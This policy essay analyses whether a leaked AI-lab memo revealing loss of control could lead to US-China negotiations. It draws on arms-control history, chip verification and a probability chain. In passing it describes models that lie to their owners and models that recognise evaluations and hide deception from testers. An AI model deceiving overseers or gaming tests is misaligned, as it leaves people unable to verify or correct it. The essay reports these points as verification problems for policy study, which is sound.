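The effect of a leak would depend heavily on what the memo revealed. If it showed only capability, as the Mythos draft did, Beijing would learn that a rival had a better tool. The usual response is to want the same tool, and perhaps rules about who may use it. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University, lists security evaluations of Mythos among the events that gave the two governments a reason to discuss guardrails. But the alarm it describes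 was among American and European regulators and banks, and the shared enemy was criminals and terrorists, so neither government had to doubt its own laboratories.

A document that showed loss of control would give China a reason to doubt its own systems, if Chinese engineers had built them in similar ways. It would also make the American model less worth copying. However, Beijing might welcome the news that its rival was in trouble and might have to stop. A real memo would probably show high capability as well as loss of control, because a model has to be very capable before its disobedience frightens anyone. The memo in *AI 2027* comes with news that the system can help make biological weapons. Readers in Beijing could take that as a reason either to stop or to speed up.

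American officials treated the Sverdlovsk outbreak almost entirely as evidence that Moscow was cheating. They were right about the cheating, but the outbreak was also a laboratory accident, and they could have treated it as a warning about the dangers of handling anthrax anywhere. Their reaction suggests that when a rival has an accident, a government first asks what the rival was doing, and only later, if at all, whether the same thing could happen at home.

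### Choosing talks over the alternatives

China has plausible reasons to prefer talks, since a freeze would suit the side that is behind, as in *AI 2027*. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Fudan's researchers say private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States.

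Other figures suggest a narrower gap. Fudan University also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on a popular ranking in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". A government that believes it is about to catch up has much less reason to accept a freeze. Chinese leaders' private view of the gap may therefore affect their decision more than anything in a leaked memo.

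Chinese companies have also built their position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Roughly 70 per cent of adapted models on Hugging Face derive from Chinese ones, according to Schaefer's podcast. An agreement to restrict dangerous models would limit this strategy, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it.

A rival could also steal models and negotiate at the same time. Beijing agreed to a dialogue weeks after the White House accused Chinese groups of distilling American models, which means training cheaper models on the American models' answers. A leaked memo showing that an American model was powerful and obedient would make that model more worth stealing. If the memo showed that the model lied to its owners, a cautious rival might not steal it, but a confident one might do so anyway, expecting to fix the fault.

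An attack on an American laboratory is far less likely, because the United States could retaliate. The invasion of Iraq, which followed Curveball's false report, is a warning about what a strong government may do when it believes it has found a danger in a weak country, but China would be facing a country at least as strong as itself. Sabotage that China could deny would be less risky, and AI agents that can break into computer systems may make it easier. Sabotage should worry planners most, since a frightening memo would give Beijing both a motive and a public excuse.

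Chinese official comments in September still favoured talking. After calling the American executives' plan a club that had written its rules before inviting its guests, China Daily said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". A government that has not promised to slow down gives up little by talking, so this premise is easy to satisfy if "talks" means meetings, but much harder if it means bargaining over limits.

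### Getting an answer

Even if a rival is willing to negotiate, the other government must be willing too. Washington never answered Russia's last letter about the trilateral germ weapons talks, and the first US-China dialogue on AI stopped in much the same way. The two governments scheduled a second round after the Geneva meeting of 2024, but it never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University.

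A leak could change the American answer through domestic politics. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Incoming committee leaders have promised investigations. If Congress obtained a damaging memo, its hearings would give the document more authority than a newspaper could. Some Democrats already want more than hearings, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA.

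But the president conducts diplomacy, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. He has rejected both a slowdown and international regulation, though VOA quotes him saying of the technology in November that "we have to watch it".

Bessent's explanation of the 2026 talks makes negotiations after a leak look less likely. He said that Washington could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". On this view, American officials negotiate when they feel strong. A memo showing that their best system was out of control would remove that confidence, and some officials would argue for hiding the weakness. Others might then see, for the first time, something that America needed from an agreement. No one can predict which group would win, but it would depend on whether the president was personally frightened.

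The Nvidia scandal that autumn is a recent example of how Washington can respond to a damaging revelation about China. After the report about Jensen Huang and the suspected Chinese agent, members of both parties called for investigations and tighter controls on chip sales. Trump instead lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Suspicion was a natural response to a story about espionage, but a leaked laboratory memo would also raise the question of who else had seen it. If Congress investigated the leak, it might spend more time looking for spies than considering a treaty.

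If the leak came from a Chinese laboratory, Washington would be questioning Beijing. Schaefer's podcast suggests, based on China's handling of Covid-19, that the Chinese government would close itself off after a major AI incident and withhold what had happened. That would resemble Moscow's conduct over Sverdlovsk.

### Agreeing on something to check

Computer chips offer the best hope for verification, because inspectors can count them and training a powerful model takes a great many. Researchers at Fudan University call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity, but they mean trade in chips, not inspections.

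The same trade shows how quickly hardware arouses suspicion. American rules of January 2026 require Nvidia's H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, which increased Chinese fears of tampering or backdoors. Many verification plans would go further and fit monitoring equipment to the chips or data centres. A government that distrusts a chip after a routine test will hardly trust one with a foreign monitoring device, unless its own engineers can take the device apart.

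Counting chips also cannot show whether a model is honest. If a leaked memo described a deceptive model, the natural response would be joint testing, but Coxon says that models now recognise when someone is testing them and that researchers regard this as routine. A model could therefore pass because it is safe or because it recognised the test and hid its deception. Visitors to Russia had a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when their hosts knew which rooms they wanted to see, although they could at least inspect those rooms with their own torches.

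American rules for American companies provide little basis for an agreement with China. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the arrangement is voluntary, rules out any compulsory licence and does not state what the government should look for. Washington could not promise Beijing checks that it does not carry out at home. The two countries are also building separate institutions. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while 24 have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on supplies of chips and other materials.

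The Trilateral Statement of 1992 is a discouraging precedent, because Russia kept visitors out of its military sites even after admitting its biological weapons programme. An AI agreement reached in alarm after a leak would probably start from a weaker position, because inspectors would not yet have an agreed method. The two governments might agree to something smaller, such as a duty to report when a model attacks a system abroad. The victims would know about such attacks, so each side could catch at least some that the other failed to report.

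### Six steps at 70 per cent

A chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely result. If each of the six premises had a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the truth of one did not change the chances of the others, the chance that all six hold would be 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12 per cent. The 70 per cent is an invented figure, because nobody has measured these chances. A reader who thinks it is too high for the premise about an American answer, or too low for the one about Chinese belief, can substitute other figures.

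The steps are not independent, and this could change the result a great deal. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of leak. One follows a disaster that has frightened both governments, and each step then has a 95 per cent chance. The other comes in a calm month, and each step has a 45 per cent chance. Each step still has a 70 per cent chance on average, but the whole chain succeeds about 74 per cent of the time after a disaster and less than 1 per cent of the time in a calm month. The overall chance is therefore about 37 per cent, about three times the first answer.

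Several of the premises are connected in this way. Convincing evidence would help Beijing to believe the memo, to fear for its own models and to expect that Washington was frightened too. A recent accident would do the same and give negotiators a subject. The accident may then deserve most of the credit for any talks, as the July break-ins probably do for the incident channel.

In other cases, what makes one step more likely makes another less likely. The more dangerous the model, the more tempting it is to race for it. The more closely a laboratory guards a finding, the more likely it is to surprise foreign spies, but the harder it is for outsiders to confirm. A leak that humiliates Washington may make Beijing keener to talk and Washington less willing to reply. Such conflicts could push the overall chance below 12 per cent. If each of six steps has a 70 per cent chance, the overall chance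 could mathematically be anything from zero to 70 per cent.

Even a reliable probability for the whole chain of premises would not measure how much a leak adds, because talks might happen without one. The United States and China began their AI dialogue in 2026 for reasons that had more to do with trade than with any document. If the chance of serious negotiations was already 20 per cent and a leak raised it to 25, the leak would have added five percentage points, even if talks began soon afterwards.
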